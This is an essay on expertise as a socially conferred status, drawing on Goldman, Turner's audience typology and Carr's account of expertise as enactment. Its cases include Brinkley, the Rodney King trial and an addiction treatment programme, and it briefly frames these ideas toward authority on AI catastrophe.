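# Expertise as a socially conferred status, and what this view implies for authority on AI catastrophe

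## What does it mean to say that expertise is conferred?

In ordinary speech, an expert is someone who knows a subject far better than most people do, or who can do something most people cannot, such as a surgeon, a structural engineer or a tax lawyer. Other people depend on experts and mostly cannot check their work, so they tend to take the expert's word. Philosophers have worried about the gap between having knowledge and being believed since Plato, whose Socrates asks in the *Charmides* whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one.

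In the later twentieth century, several sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers proposed that expertise is in some sense conferred. In some accounts, people are experts because others treat them as experts. In other accounts, a web of people, instruments and institutions makes expert work possible. Three such accounts matter most here. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, asks how audiences come to accept the authority of experts. The anthropologist E. Summerson Carr studies expertise as something people do. The sociologist Gil Eyal traces it to networks and denies that it is only an attribution, meaning credit that others give. This disagreement matters for the dispute over AI catastrophe (loss of life on a very large scale, human extinction or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI), where people with very different backgrounds claim the authority to speak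 and there is no past case against which to check their claims.

"Conferred" can mean at least four things, and writers on the subject slide from one to another. Separating them takes two prior definitions.

### Competence and expert status

Competence is knowing, or being able to do, what a subject requires, whether or not anyone notices. A person has expert status when some audience treats their word on the subject as something it should accept. A person can have either without the other.

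| | An audience accepts their word | No audience accepts their word |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | A surgeon with a long record of successful operations, to whom other doctors send their own relatives | Cassandra, the Trojan princess of Greek myth, who foretold the fall of her city and whom nobody believed |
| **Not competent** | A quack with a full waiting room | A man who has never opened a medical book and whom nobody asks about medicine |

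John Brinkley attracted thousands of patients. In the 1920s he grafted pieces of goat testicle into Kansas men as a cure for impotence. He had a radio station and a state medical licence, which the Kansas medical board did not revoke until 1930.

Cassandra's cell contains two kinds of people. People heard Cassandra and did not believe her. In *Expertise*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2016) describes an expert who has just arrived in a town where people know nothing about her and have not yet heard her. The table also doesn't show that status is relative to an audience. Brinkley's patients accepted his word in the same years that the American Medical Association was denouncing him, so he belongs in both columns.

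*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) supplied the terms that philosophers now use for this contrast. An objective expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a domain, does better than the vast majority of people at believing truths and avoiding errors in it, and has the skill to apply that knowledge to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an objective expert, whether or not that belief is true. The second definition depends on the first, because the reputation is for competence. Anyone who wants to drop the objective notion therefore has to explain what an audience believes when it believes that a person is an expert.

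### Four claims under one name

The first idea, the causal claim, is that recognition *causes* people to become experts. A medical student passes an examination because examiners judge her fit, and this admits her to a ward where senior surgeons let her hold a retractor, later a scalpel, and correct her as she goes. A hospital post brings patients, equipment and colleagues who argue with her, and publication brings more argument. At each step, other people's good opinion gives her access to practice that makes her better. Jamie Carlin Watson notes in *Expertise and Society* that people whom other experts do not judge competent may be unable to get a doctorate, publish in journals or join professional societies. He also describes the view of the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans that a person acquires expertise by immersion in the language of those who already work in the field.

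All of this is compatible with competence being objective. Watson points out that people invented seconds and minutes, yet the fastest runner still wins the race. The causal claim also has exceptions. In Goldman's example, someone can become an expert on the history of opera through her own reading.

The constitutive claim is much stronger. It holds that being an expert consists in being recognized as one, so once we know how others treat a person, there is nothing more to ask about whether they are an expert. Goldman takes as representative a line from the philosopher Matt Stichter, who says we can always reply to anyone who announces that they are an expert, "Only if we say you are." André Kukla distinguished causal from constitutive claims in another debate, over whether scientists construct facts. In the account of his distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*,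 causal constructivists think that human activity brings facts about and sustains them, whereas constitutive constructivists think that what we call facts about the world are really facts about human activity. On the constitutive claim, an expert is like a banknote, which is money only while people go on accepting it, rather than a bridge, which carries traffic once built whatever people think of it.

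Some of the claim's appeal comes from a shift in what "expert" means. In *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2016) uses the word for someone who advises a client at the client's request. He quotes with approval a 1973 remark that expertness is "an ascribed quality, a badge", which only a client can give. In that sense the constitutive claim is true almost by definition, because nobody can be an adviser without someone to advise. This does not show that the adviser's knowledge consists in the client's opinion of it, and Grundmann allows that knowledge can exist without expertise in his sense.

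Expertise also seems to depend on whom a person is compared with. In *Expertise Explained*, Miranda Vilchis describes a man from twenty-first-century Beijing who would count as an expert mathematician beside Descartes or Fibonacci but is far from being one at home. His status changes with the comparison, not with anyone's opinion of him, so the example doesn't support the constitutive claim. Goldman rejects that claim because a reputation can be missing or undeserved, but he also treats expertise as relative to a comparison group. He counts the best physician of the eighth century as an expert by the standard of his contemporaries, although that physician held many more false medical beliefs than an average doctor does now.

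The symmetry rule, by contrast, is an instruction about how to do research. Barry Barnes and David Bloor, of the Edinburgh school in the sociology of science, held that all beliefs are on a par with respect to the causes of their credibility. Bloor's 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* had already required that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs" (quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*). Suppose a historian wants to know why some patients believed Brinkley and others believed a good surgeon in the next county. Under the rule, she may not say that patients trusted the surgeon because the surgeon was right and trusted Brinkley because of advertising. She has to ask the same questions about both: who vouched for them, what the patients had seen of earlier results, and where else the patients could have gone. Results can therefore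 be part of the explanation, as something patients saw. Bloor also expected non-social causes to play a part.

A researcher can follow the rule without believing that Brinkley was as good as the surgeon, but still needs to understand the subject. In Physics World, a sociologist of science explains that the method suspends appeals to "truth" and "the facts", and recalls abandoning a study of the theory of amorphous semiconductors after about thirteen interviews, having failed to understand enough of the physics.

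Barnes and Bloor went further than the symmetry rule. They also made the philosophical claim that "there are no context-free or super-cultural norms of rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard objection to using such work against science. Sociologists use evidence and inference much as scientists do, so if their case studies discredit those procedures, the case studies are discredited too. Bloor and his colleagues answered that they were not trying to debunk anything and that they "honour science by imitation". Whether or not critics should accept that answer, the objection applies only to using the case studies to debunk science. A researcher can follow the symmetry rule during an inquiry and hold ordinary views about truth before and after it.

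The last claim, the authority claim, is that a person needs recognition to have the right to be deferred to. It mattered in practice in September 2021, when the committee that advises the British government on vaccines declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccination for all healthy children aged 12 to 15, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it for that age group. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) ask what a parent could do when experts disagree like this. The credentials and track records on the two sides may look similar, and a parent who could weigh the evidence alone would hardly need experts. The paper defines expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts to provide reliable information in their field. It then argues that on subjects that touch the public's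 interests, nobody can be an expert of the relevant type without that trust. This turns the authority claim into the constitutive claim, restricted to those subjects.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that this confuses two kinds of authority. Political authority is power over people, and a ruler whom nobody obeys has lost it. Epistemic authority concerns what others ought to believe, and a speaker with a better view of the matter keeps it even if, like Cassandra, she is believed by nobody. But Watson concedes that Cassandra's contemporaries were not to blame, just as guests at a barbecue are not to blame for ignoring medical remarks from a neighbour they have no reason to think is a doctor. In his view, withholding trust becomes irresponsible once evidence of the speaker's competence is within listeners' reach and they have taken it in.

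Most of the argument seems to depend on that concession. If Watson is right, a listener's duty to defer depends on the evidence the listener has about the speaker, not on the speaker's competence alone or on whether the audience actually trusts the speaker. Giubilini and colleagues are still right that cognitive authority, the power to get listeners to accept one's claims as true without proving them, depends on recognition. A chief medical officer whom nobody trusts may be correct about vaccines but will still fail to get anyone vaccinated by saying so.

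### Licences, credentials and associations

The view of expertise as an attribution owes a great deal to the sociology of the professions. In the mid-twentieth century, sociologists in that field mostly asked which traits set medicine and law apart from other work, and listed long training in abstract knowledge, a code of ethics, an association and a licence. On this approach, the knowledge came first and society then gave it the recognition it deserved. In the 1950s Everett Hughes, at Chicago, asked instead in what circumstances the people in an occupation try to turn it into a profession. He drew attention to the licence, which is permission to do what others may not, and to what he called the mandate, a group's claim to tell everyone else how to think about the matters in its charge.

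Eliot Freidson's *Profession of Medicine* (1970) applied the argument to medicine, its hardest case. Freidson argued that doctors owe their position to organised control over their own work, which they obtained by persuading an influential part of society that the work had special value. The history of British medicine gives him some support. The Medical Act of 1858 set up a single register so that the public could tell qualified practitioners from unqualified ones. Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery nine years later, and bacteriology came later still, so doctors had official recognition before they had much of the competence that now seems to justify it. Magali Sarfatti Larson's *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) described how a group collectively standardises its training, has universities certify it, and uses the certificate to limit who may sell the service. Andrew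 Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) added that occupations compete for jurisdiction, meaning recognised control over a kind of task or problem, as psychiatrists did with the clergy over people's private troubles.

Together, these studies describe how a group gets its members recognised as experts. Licences keep competitors out by law, credentials let strangers trust their holders without investigating them, and associations let members decide who belongs to the group. Many sociologists thus came to see "expert" as a title that an organised group wins and then has to defend.

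The title of expert may still carry information. On Goldman's analysis, a credential certifies that a trainee has satisfied other experts that she knows the methods and facts they regard as fundamental. It is therefore good evidence that she agrees with them, but it is evidence of her competence only so far as they are competent themselves. Brinkley's diploma, for example, came from a Kansas City school that was notorious for selling them. Law is harder to interpret. Grundmann cites evidence that defendants without professional counsel fare worse in court. Lawyers may know something that wins cases, or courts may run on procedures that lawyers devised for dealing with one another. A theory of attribution gives little help in deciding between these explanations, because it is about who holds the title and how they came to hold it.

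Eyal begins from roughly that shortfall. He accepts a broader version of the causal claim, in which an expert task depends on a whole network as well as on the good opinion of others, but he rejects the constitutive claim. He can work within the symmetry rule, and he treats the right to deference as something won in a separate struggle over jurisdiction. Carr comes closest to the constitutive claim, though for her expertise consists in the performance rather than in the audience's approval. She accepts that training shapes the performer, describes performances without judging whether the performer is correct, and expects authority to come from the performance itself. Turner is mainly committed to the authority claim, read as a claim about cognitive authority. He explains why very different experts are accepted by asking which audience accepts each of them and why. He does not suppose that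 their competence consists in being accepted or that recognition alone produces it.

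## How does an audience turn a claim to knowledge into authority?

Turner came to the subject of experts through a worry about democracy. Every citizen has one vote, but some public decisions depend on matters that few people understand, such as how much radiation a power-station worker can safely absorb. In *Expertise, “Scientification,” and the Authority of Science*, Turner (2007) finds the same worry in the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who thought that social progress required the most enlightened people to rule and recognised that this conflicted with democracy and equality. Condorcet also wanted the state to pay for science but let scientists govern themselves.

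Modern democracies have inherited both difficulties, which Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, treats as separate problems. The problem of inequality concerns the power of citizens. If voters cannot check what a toxicologist or a central banker tells them, and cannot learn enough to argue back, then unelected experts may in effect be making the decision, and the vote is a sham. The problem of neutrality concerns the state. Liberal theorists have described democracy as "government by discussion", in which opinions compete and the state backs none of them. A state that follows this principle does not tell its citizens which religion is true. Yet it funds laboratories, consults scientists before it legislates, and has teachers pass on the scientists' conclusions to children, so a creationist parent may ask why her taxes support views she rejects.

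Turner (2007), in *Political Epistemology, Experts, and the Aggregation of Knowledge*, makes neutrality look even harder for experts to achieve. Borrowing from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, he argues that expert claims routinely negate some group or favour some faction. In his examples, scientists who proclaim Darwinism negate the Christian account of creation, and thus Christians. Claims about the human contribution to climate change favour people who want the state to regulate the economy. He also cites Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In Turner's telling, Oppenheimer insisted on technical grounds that the hydrogen bomb was unfeasible, which weakened the faction that wanted it.

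The history is more complicated than that. In October 1949 the advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and its members opposed a crash programme largely for moral and strategic reasons. This somewhat supports Turner's view, though, because the same people gave the technical estimate and the political advice in the same report, and their audience had no easy way to accept one without the other.

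If every expert claim helps some faction, the state cannot be neutral by listening only to claims that help nobody. The followers of Michel Foucault, the French historian of prisons and clinics, conclude that neutrality is impossible. They hold that expert power is inseparable from state power and is the source of the oppression and inequality that present regimes produce. According to Turner, these critics also hold that much of what people accepted as expert fact was really an expression of patriarchy or racism. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, is equally pessimistic for a different reason. He thinks that specialists form "expert cultures" with their own languages and standards, which make democratic discussion impossible because the people a decision affects can no longer join the argument about it.

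Turner rejects both conclusions. Neither gives the public much to do except submit, and he points out that many claims to expertise fail to win acceptance. For example, the US Public Health Service had endorsed adding fluoride to drinking water by 1951, but Seattle's voters rejected it in 1952.

### Authority that an audience can refuse

Turner takes his alternative from Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did most to found the sociology of science. Merton described scientists as having cognitive authority, and "authority" is the more important word. Max Weber, the German sociologist, defined authority as power that people obey because they believe it is rightful. A soldier obeys an officer because he believes the officer has a right to command him, but he hands his wallet to a robber out of fear.

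If experts' power over belief works like this, it depends on other people. For any expert, one can ask who accepts their authority, on what grounds, and whether those people could stop accepting it. Legitimation is the process by which an audience comes to accept an authority as rightful. On this view, the public has the final say over experts' claims, and accepts or rejects them much as it accepts or rejects a government.

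Turner writes only that this *appears* to solve the problem, or part of it, and he is right to be cautious, because accepting a claim that one cannot check is a weak form of control. He has a partial answer, which The Book Review's *In the Name of Reason* singles out as the interesting feature of his position. On his view, science and liberal democracy do not conflict on the face of it, because scientific method is not a private algorithm and its rationality is open to view. That is true for someone who knows the mathematics and has several years to study it, but everyone else has to judge from outside, by the experts' track record, who vouches for them and who pays them.

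A more serious gap is that some experts never seem to face the public. To find out which, Turner sorts experts by the audience that accepts them rather than by subject.

### Five kinds of audience

The typology appears in the 2001 essay, which also opens the theoretical part of Turner's *The Politics of Expertise* (2014). The book's introduction (2013) treats scientific expertise as one type among many. Origgi's *What Is An Expert That A Person May Trust Her?* (2015) briefly summarizes the whole list.

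Some experts have nearly everyone as their audience. Turner's example is the physicist, and Origgi adds the doctor. People who cannot follow quantum mechanics know that nuclear weapons explode and that their phones work, and they credit physics for both. The credit goes to the whole profession, so a newly qualified physicist shares it before she has achieved anything herself. Taxpayers fund most basic physics, but the neutrality problem is mild here because nearly all of them accept physicists as authorities, so few are forced to support opinions they reject.

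Other experts have a personal following. Origgi lists self-help writers and consultants, and Turner also discusses the massage therapist. Clients with bad backs pay her and tell their friends whether they feel better. Those who feel better return and the others go elsewhere, so over the years she builds an audience that believes in her. Nobody else has to believe in her or pay her. *Expertise as a Form of Knowledge*, a reply to the philosopher Christian Quast, gives a less comfortable account of such transactions, in which clients judge success mainly by whether they accept that the expert made a good-faith attempt, whether or not the problem has gone away.

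A theologian's audience is his sect, which exists before he begins to teach. Its members accept his authority as part of belonging to the church, and they also pay him. Outsiders have no obligation to him, and a liberal state's settled policy is to leave him alone and not fund him.

Other experts address the general public but are paid by someone who wants the public to accept what they say. Origgi's examples are members of think tanks and researchers paid by private foundations with a political agenda. The arrangement is older than think tanks, as the Russell Sage Foundation shows. Margaret Olivia Sage set it up in 1907 with her late husband's fortune. It paid investigators to document housing and working conditions in Pittsburgh, and publicised their findings to win support for reform.

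Here the analyst is funded before an audience accepts the claims. A massage therapist without satisfied clients goes out of business, but an analyst whom nobody believes can carry on for as long as the funder keeps paying. Outsiders therefore lose one way to tell whether anyone finds the work useful. Such funding doesn't make the analyst wrong, and much of what the Pittsburgh investigators reported was accurate.

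The remaining experts have as their audience officials with discretion, meaning the legal freedom to choose among courses of action without asking anyone. Turner's example is the expert in public administration, whom other public administrators accept as an authority. In 1907 reformers in New York founded a Bureau of Municipal Research, with money from donors including Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, and in 1911 the bureau opened a school to train people for public service. A graduate who took a city post would naturally take advice from people who used the methods he had learned there. Donors paid at first, and taxpayers paid once enough officials believed in the methods, though nobody had asked the taxpayers whether they believed in them.

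### Experts who answer only to officials

Turner concentrates on this arrangement because it seems to avoid the demand for legitimation. The public never meets the adviser, so it does not reject her. A resident sees a zoning rule or an exposure limit but not the memorandum behind it, and unlike a massage client, she cannot go elsewhere. Origgi uses the philosopher R. B. Friedman's version of the contrast between political and epistemic authority, in which the official is *in* authority and the adviser is *an* authority. Only the official needs to regard the adviser as an authority, because the official's position is enough to make the rule binding on the public.

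Turner argues that officials' discretion is still under democratic control, because a legislature gave it to them and can take it back. Voters can judge what the officials did without judging the memorandum, and can vote against the politicians who let them do it. The adviser's authority is then legitimate at one or two removes, like most of what civil servants do. Turner therefore concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist, contrary to the claims of the critics.

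This control exists in principle, but each link in the chain needs somebody who can notice a failure. A voter who doesn't know that an agency chose one exposure limit out of three, on a particular committee's advice, can't vote on that choice, and she won't learn of it from illnesses that appear thirty years later. I think Turner has shown that officials' experts are not inherently beyond democratic control. How often anyone exercises that control is an empirical question that the essay's argument does not answer.

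*Bureaucrats and expertise* examines 52 regulations in six jurisdictions and considers the bureaucrat as an expert, as a mobiliser of other people's expertise and as the servant of experts. In each role, it finds reason to doubt that expertise is an important source of influence. Where experts do have influence, the study attributes it to their status. This gives some reason not to fear that specialists are secretly governing. It also fits Turner's view fairly well, since an audience confers status. But many people work on a formal regulation, so the study may tell us less about the everyday decisions that an official makes alone.

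Origgi argues that officials' experts and subsidised experts both breach the principle of neutrality, because political authorities are delegating part of their power to people whose opinions they have selected. The charge fits officials' experts better than subsidised ones. Neutrality binds only the state, so a private foundation that pays for research may take sides, as any citizen may.

Origgi's hardest case is the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. In March 2009 a panel of scientists and officials met to assess the risk around the town, and six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Origgi thinks the panel clearly underestimated the risk, and she asks whether underestimating a probability is not already a political choice. A court convicted six scientists and one official of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. The people of L'Aquila had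 no opportunity to accept or refuse the panel's authority before it affected them, and the later prosecution mostly failed to hold the panel accountable. Origgi would give citizens a voice in how an expert report connects to policy, but leave the contents of the report to the experts.

*Experts within Democracy* (Agassi, 2015), a review of Turner's book, praises its defence of experts' role in democratic society but objects that Turner sometimes goes into more detail than democratic principles require, and aims at levels of adequacy that democracy cannot always reach. The objection also gives a reason to doubt Turner's optimism. If voters often cannot supervise expert advice as closely as he would like, officials' experts escape supervision more often than the argument from delegated discretion suggests.

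Evan Selinger's 2014 review, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, raised the problem of getting academics' knowledge into public discussion. Turner (2014), in *Thinking Epistemically about Experts and Publics*, replied that Selinger had captured his main concerns, conceded that several of the book's essays touch on this problem without developing it, and set out to approach it with the book's basic ideas. The concession matters because the typology sorts experts by audience. It therefore starts with claims that already have one, and has little to offer on knowledge that never reaches anyone outside academia.

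Collins and Evans argue that the worry has shifted from legitimacy to extension, since nobody now knows how far the public's right to take part in technical decisions should go. They want a theory that keeps expertise separate from political rights.

### Whether results are a kind of acceptance

Turner's account is most convincing for physics, and it also seems to need something besides acceptance there. Physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and the explosion did not depend on anyone's opinion of them. If the public accepts physicists because of results like that, then its acceptance has a cause other than acceptance.

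A defender of Turner can answer that only *beliefs* about results move an audience. Brinkley's patients also believed they had seen results, and the symmetry rule applies equally to their trust and the public's trust in physics. This still doesn't explain why physicists have convinced almost everyone, including people with strong reasons to resist, while Brinkley convinced some men for some years.

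The Soviet Union's treatment of genetics and physics in the late 1940s comes close to an experiment on this question. In August 1948 the government endorsed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and geneticists lost their posts. Ideologues then planned a conference for March 1949 to purge physics of "idealism", by which they meant much of relativity and quantum mechanics. The government cancelled it. Historians disagree about the reason, but the country was five months away from testing its first atomic bomb. Lysenko had the same powerful audience, but weather, soil, bad statistics and frightened farm managers could obscure the failure of his theories, whereas a bomb built on false physics would not have exploded.

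So an audience that would prefer to believe something else can be corrected by results, but only in some subjects. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* offers a way to identify them. A cognitive island is a domain in which only experts can evaluate other experts. This happens when non-experts have no test for expertise in the domain, and the domain has no link to another that does have such a test. Physics as a whole is not an island, because it connects to engineering and anyone can see whether a bridge stands.

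Patients often cannot judge for themselves whether a treatment works. For centuries they saw doctors bleed people who then recovered, as most sick people do anyway, and concluded that bleeding worked. Finding out what a treatment does takes a comparison group, as in the British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948, and ordinary patients rely on statisticians to interpret the comparison. Accepting doctors because of their results therefore means accepting a second set of experts, who report what those results were.

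Even physics has parts that the public has no way to test. One example, discussed in Turner's *Normal Accidents of Expertise* (2010), is the count of neutrinos from the sun. From the late 1960s Raymond Davis counted them with a tank of dry-cleaning fluid deep in the Homestake gold mine, and he found about a third of the number that theory predicted. For about thirty years physicists could not tell whether the fault lay in the experiment, the model of the sun or the theory of neutrinos. Around 2001 measurements in Canada confirmed that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth, and that Davis's tank had been missing the changed ones. Turner takes the case to show that complex systems, even in modern physics, can produce failures of knowledge that last for decades.

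The public did not stop trusting physicists over this, and had no reason to, since that trust came from bombs and transistors. Because acceptance by results attaches to a whole profession, it also covers claims that have no results yet. This will matter when people with a record of building AI systems speak about a catastrophe that has not happened.

### What the typology cannot say about truth

Theologians in thirteenth-century Paris had an audience that included practically everyone around them, from peasants to kings, so on Turner's scheme they belong with today's physicists. Their successors belong with the sects because the audience for theology has shrunk, even if theologians know as much as they did then. A physicist would distinguish her case from the theologian's by pointing to the bomb and the transistor, but the typology covers whether an audience was impressed by results without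 covering whether the results were real.

Knowing who trusts an expert and who pays them gives a listener reasons to look harder at some claims, but it doesn't settle whether those claims are true. A researcher paid by an oil company may be right about a particular chemical, and a panel that the whole public trusts may be wrong.

In *Massive Error*, Turner (2019) considers cases where a whole field is wrong. Laypeople are usually advised to follow the consensus and the accepted standards, but in such cases both are part of the error. Turner also argues that barriers to entry are hard to separate from the concept of expertise itself. A qualification that keeps out quacks may also keep out the person who has spotted the mistake. He doubts that the single big barrier of having to become a "qualified" scientist handles this problem better than putting every idea through peer review and a grant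 committee.

Turner's theory of legitimation offers little help to someone who has accepted an error that the recognised experts share. The experts will confirm it, and the public, which could refuse their authority, has mostly learned what it believes about the subject from them. An outside check would require a failure that people can recognise without the experts' help, and many fields produce no such failures.

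## What do people do when they act as experts?

Turner's audiences mostly judge experts slowly, by noticing what physicists build or whether a friend's back still hurts. A juror has a few weeks at most and has to judge an expert witness largely by watching and listening to her. Carr (2010) examines encounters like this in *Enactments of Expertise*, a review of anthropological research on experts in many settings, and argues that expertise is something people do rather than something they possess.

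For Carr, expertise starts as activity, though we usually speak of it as something a person has, such as a sommelier's palate or a doctor's medical knowledge. The sommelier tilts the glass, sniffs and names a region while the guests wait. After enough of this, people describe what they have watched as something inside the sommelier. Carr calls the performance itself, in talk and in the handling of objects, an enactment. The word doesn't imply pretence. A surgeon who operates well is enacting expertise, and so is an actor playing a surgeon, though the actor couldn't keep it up with a real patient.

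Carr argues that expertise is both interactional and ideological. It is interactional because enacting it takes an object (a wine, a painting, an X-ray), someone who speaks about the object and an audience. It is ideological because it rests on what anthropologists of language call ideology, the shared assumptions about which ways of speaking and knowing deserve respect. A village midwife and a hospital obstetrician may both correctly predict a difficult birth, but whose prediction counts as expert depends on a ranking of kinds of knowledge that neither of them invented and that changes over time.

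In Carr's account, expertise depends on the performer's skill and the object as well as the onlookers' opinion, so she does not quite hold the constitutive claim, which Leonardi (2012) sets out as social constructivism. A man who freezes when the waiter hands him the glass has failed to enact expertise, whatever the guests believed about him when he sat down.

### Four processes

Carr names four processes that together constitute expertise: socialisation, evaluation, institutionalisation and naturalisation.

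Through socialisation, people get to know a class of objects closely and learn to communicate that familiarity. For *Professional Vision*, Goodwin (1994) filmed both kinds of learning at a field school for young archaeologists in the United States. A professor, Ann, and a student, Sue, are mapping the layers of soil in the side of a square pit. Sue is supposed to measure points along the surface and call out the numbers for Ann to plot on graph paper. Ann corrects her before she has called out a number, because she sees the tape measure moving to the wrong place. She tells Sue to measure wherever the slope changes. Sue understands the words but still goes to the wrong place, so Ann points to where the ground stops being flat. Sue is learning to find a change of slope in actual dirt, and to do it in a way that lets Ann see she has found it.

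Evaluation creates an asymmetry between the person judging and the person or object being judged. Jacoby and Gonzales (1991), in *The Constitution of Expert-Novice in Scientific Discourse*, studied about 60 hours of video of a university physics group. In one meeting Ron, the professor, tells Miguel, a doctoral student, that a slide naming other physicists has to give full references to their papers. Miguel says "Yeah. Okay", and adds them by the next week. Jacoby and Gonzales call Ron's implied claim to know better a *candidate*, which the other person can ratify or reject in the next move of the conversation. Miguel ratifies it by not objecting. At other moments in the same meetings a junior member is treated as the one who knows more, and the positions can switch within a single exchange. So rank presumably helps determine who is the expert at a given moment, but doesn't settle it.

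Institutionalisation organises ways of knowing and gives them official standing, so that they outlast any one conversation. The archaeology students fill in a form describing the dirt they dig up. To record its colour, they wet a sample and hold it under the holes in a Munsell chart, a book of colour patches that archaeologists use worldwide. The patches are glossy and the dirt is not, many samples fall between two patches, and two students looking at the same sample can disagree. The finished form does not record this doubt. The form's designer has also decided in advance what the students will look for, even if the designer never visits the pit.

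Naturalisation is the step at which people come to treat the performances as a body of knowledge that experts own. The linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein studied how connoisseurs talk about wine. A tasting note follows a conventional order, from the wine's look to its smell, taste and finish, and it mixes technical terms with words that people also use of one another, such as "elegant" or "refined". Silverstein argued that people who describe wine in these terms come across as having the same qualities themselves. Listeners take this way of talking as a sign of good taste, even if the speaker learned it on an evening course.

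### How a police sergeant taught a jury to see

Goodwin's other case, a criminal trial, has all four processes with much more at stake. On 3 March 1991 a man in an apartment across the street filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. When the tape aired on television, many people assumed that convictions were almost automatic. At the trial of four officers in 1992, the chief prosecutor treated the tape as a record that nobody could rebut. The defence made the tape its main evidence too, and argued that jurors could understand it only if they learned how police officers look at a suspect. *Contested Vision* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 1997) sums up the defence's case as the claim that the beating was an example of careful police craftwork.

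The defence relied on what Goodwin calls a coding scheme, a fixed set of categories for sorting what an observer sees. The police academy taught officers to escalate force when a suspect is aggressive and to reduce it when he cooperates. An expert witness applied this rule to the tape and found ten separate uses of force, each with an escalation, a de-escalation and a period of assessment. When the tape showed King being hit again, the expert agreed that the period of de-escalation had ended. That is close to a tautology, as Goodwin admits, but it let jurors see a procedure where they had seen a beating. A defence chart of police tools also put kicks on the same level as the metal baton.

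Under this rule the suspect's behaviour determines the officers' response, so the jury had to study King. Sergeant Charles Duke, a Los Angeles police expert on the use of force, showed them how, and commentators thought him the most persuasive witness in the trial. When the prosecutor observed that King seemed to be moving into position for handcuffs, and that an officer was already reaching for a pair, Duke would not call the movement non-aggressive. He pointed on the screen to a foot lying flat, a leg beginning to bend, and buttocks that had "started to rise". By repeatedly saying "starting to", he presented each tiny movement as the beginning of an attack. One of the defence lawyers also mounted enlarged frames from the tape on a board more than a metre long, and laid clear sheets over them with King's body outlined in thick white lines. The officers were not outlined and became background.

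Duke was selective about what he would interpret. The prosecutor asked whether it concerned him that an officer had stepped on the back of King's neck, and he said it did not. When asked what King was perceiving, he said he had never been a suspect and didn't know. Duke could speak for the officers' perceptions because he had the same training. People whom the police have beaten do not form a profession, so nobody could testify as an expert on what those movements feel like to the person on the ground. King himself testified at a second trial, but he could not say whether the force was unreasonable, because he had no expertise in the constitution or the use of force. The court enforced the kind of ranking of knowledge that Carr has in mind when she calls expertise ideological.

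The first jury acquitted all four officers of assault. At a federal trial in 1993, a jury convicted two of them of violating King's civil rights. By then the prosecutors had their own interpretation of the events. They said King's leg moved because muscles jerk when a metal club hits them. They also pointed to the officers who stood by and watched, and to the slight build of the officer who went in alone to handcuff King, who had been described as a giant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *King Jury May Hear New Expert on Use of Force*, they expected to call their own expert, James Fyfe, a professor of criminal justice who had served in the New York police, to counter a sergeant who defended every blow.

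Goodwin's transcripts are very good evidence of how Duke's testimony worked as a performance, but weaker evidence that it decided the verdict. The first jury had no Black members and sat in a mostly white suburb. The second jury heard different charges, after the riots that followed the first verdict. Goodwin recorded the first trial from television and could attend only the prosecution's closing arguments at the second.

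A lawyer for one of the officers, quoted by Goodwin, had a simpler explanation. He said the defence's experts do not have to be better than the prosecution's, because jurors who watch experts disagree will wonder how a layperson could be sure beyond reasonable doubt. If he was right, Duke didn't need cognitive authority, since the jurors didn't have to accept what he told them. He only had to come across as someone they could not reasonably dismiss. Carr's account fits this well, because a performance can succeed without convincing anybody if the setting doesn't require that.

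### Talking like someone in recovery

Carr's *Scripting Addiction* (2011) draws on her fieldwork at an American treatment programme for homeless women who used drugs. The counsellors there believed that addiction cuts people off from their feelings and leads them to deceive themselves and others, so they treated honest talk about inner states as both the cure and the sign that it was working. In group sessions they taught clients to name what they felt and to admit to being addicts. A client who talked instead about her landlord, or about how the programme was run, was liable to be told that she was in denial. The counsellors' opinion of a client could affect her housing and sometimes her chances of keeping her children.

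The clients worked out what the counsellors were listening for, and some learned to produce it fluently without meaning it, which they called "flipping the script". This took skill, since a woman had to understand the counsellors' theory of addiction well enough to say what a recovering person would say at that moment, with the right hesitation. The counsellors knew this happened but could not reliably detect it, because the clients had learned to produce the features the counsellors listened for.

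So a performance can succeed even when the performer is not in the state that listeners take it to express. These women were performing sobriety, and the conclusion extends safely to people who perform knowledge only where audiences judge knowledge by talk, as the counsellors judged sobriety. Audiences often do this, for example at job interviews and on television. The comparison is weaker where they have other evidence, just as a urine test detects recent drug use whatever the client says about her feelings. The clients were also not faking everything, since they had mastered a language. Harry Collins and Robert Evans have used what they call Imitation Games to test how much people who cannot do the work can achieve through such mastery.

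The clients' performances also affected the counsellors' standing. A counsellor who tells a woman that she is hiding from her pain makes a candidate claim to expertise, in Jacoby and Gonzales's sense, and a client who tearfully agrees ratifies it. Even if she agrees only because she wants to keep her room, the counsellor gets what looks like confirmation that the method works. A programme that teaches clients what to say, and then judges its results by what they say, can collect this kind of apparent evidence of its competence for years.

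### Experts who have to play it down

People do not always have to sound like experts to come across as experts. In Danish mental health care, people who have used the services now work as experts because of that experience. Sine Kirkegaard, a researcher at the Danish Center for Social Science Research, used field notes and interviews to study when others accept this expertise and when they dispute it. She found that service users have to play down any formal recognition they could claim, deflect challenges to their standing as the people who know best about lay experience, and take responsibility for "tinkering" with knowledge in their own daily lives.

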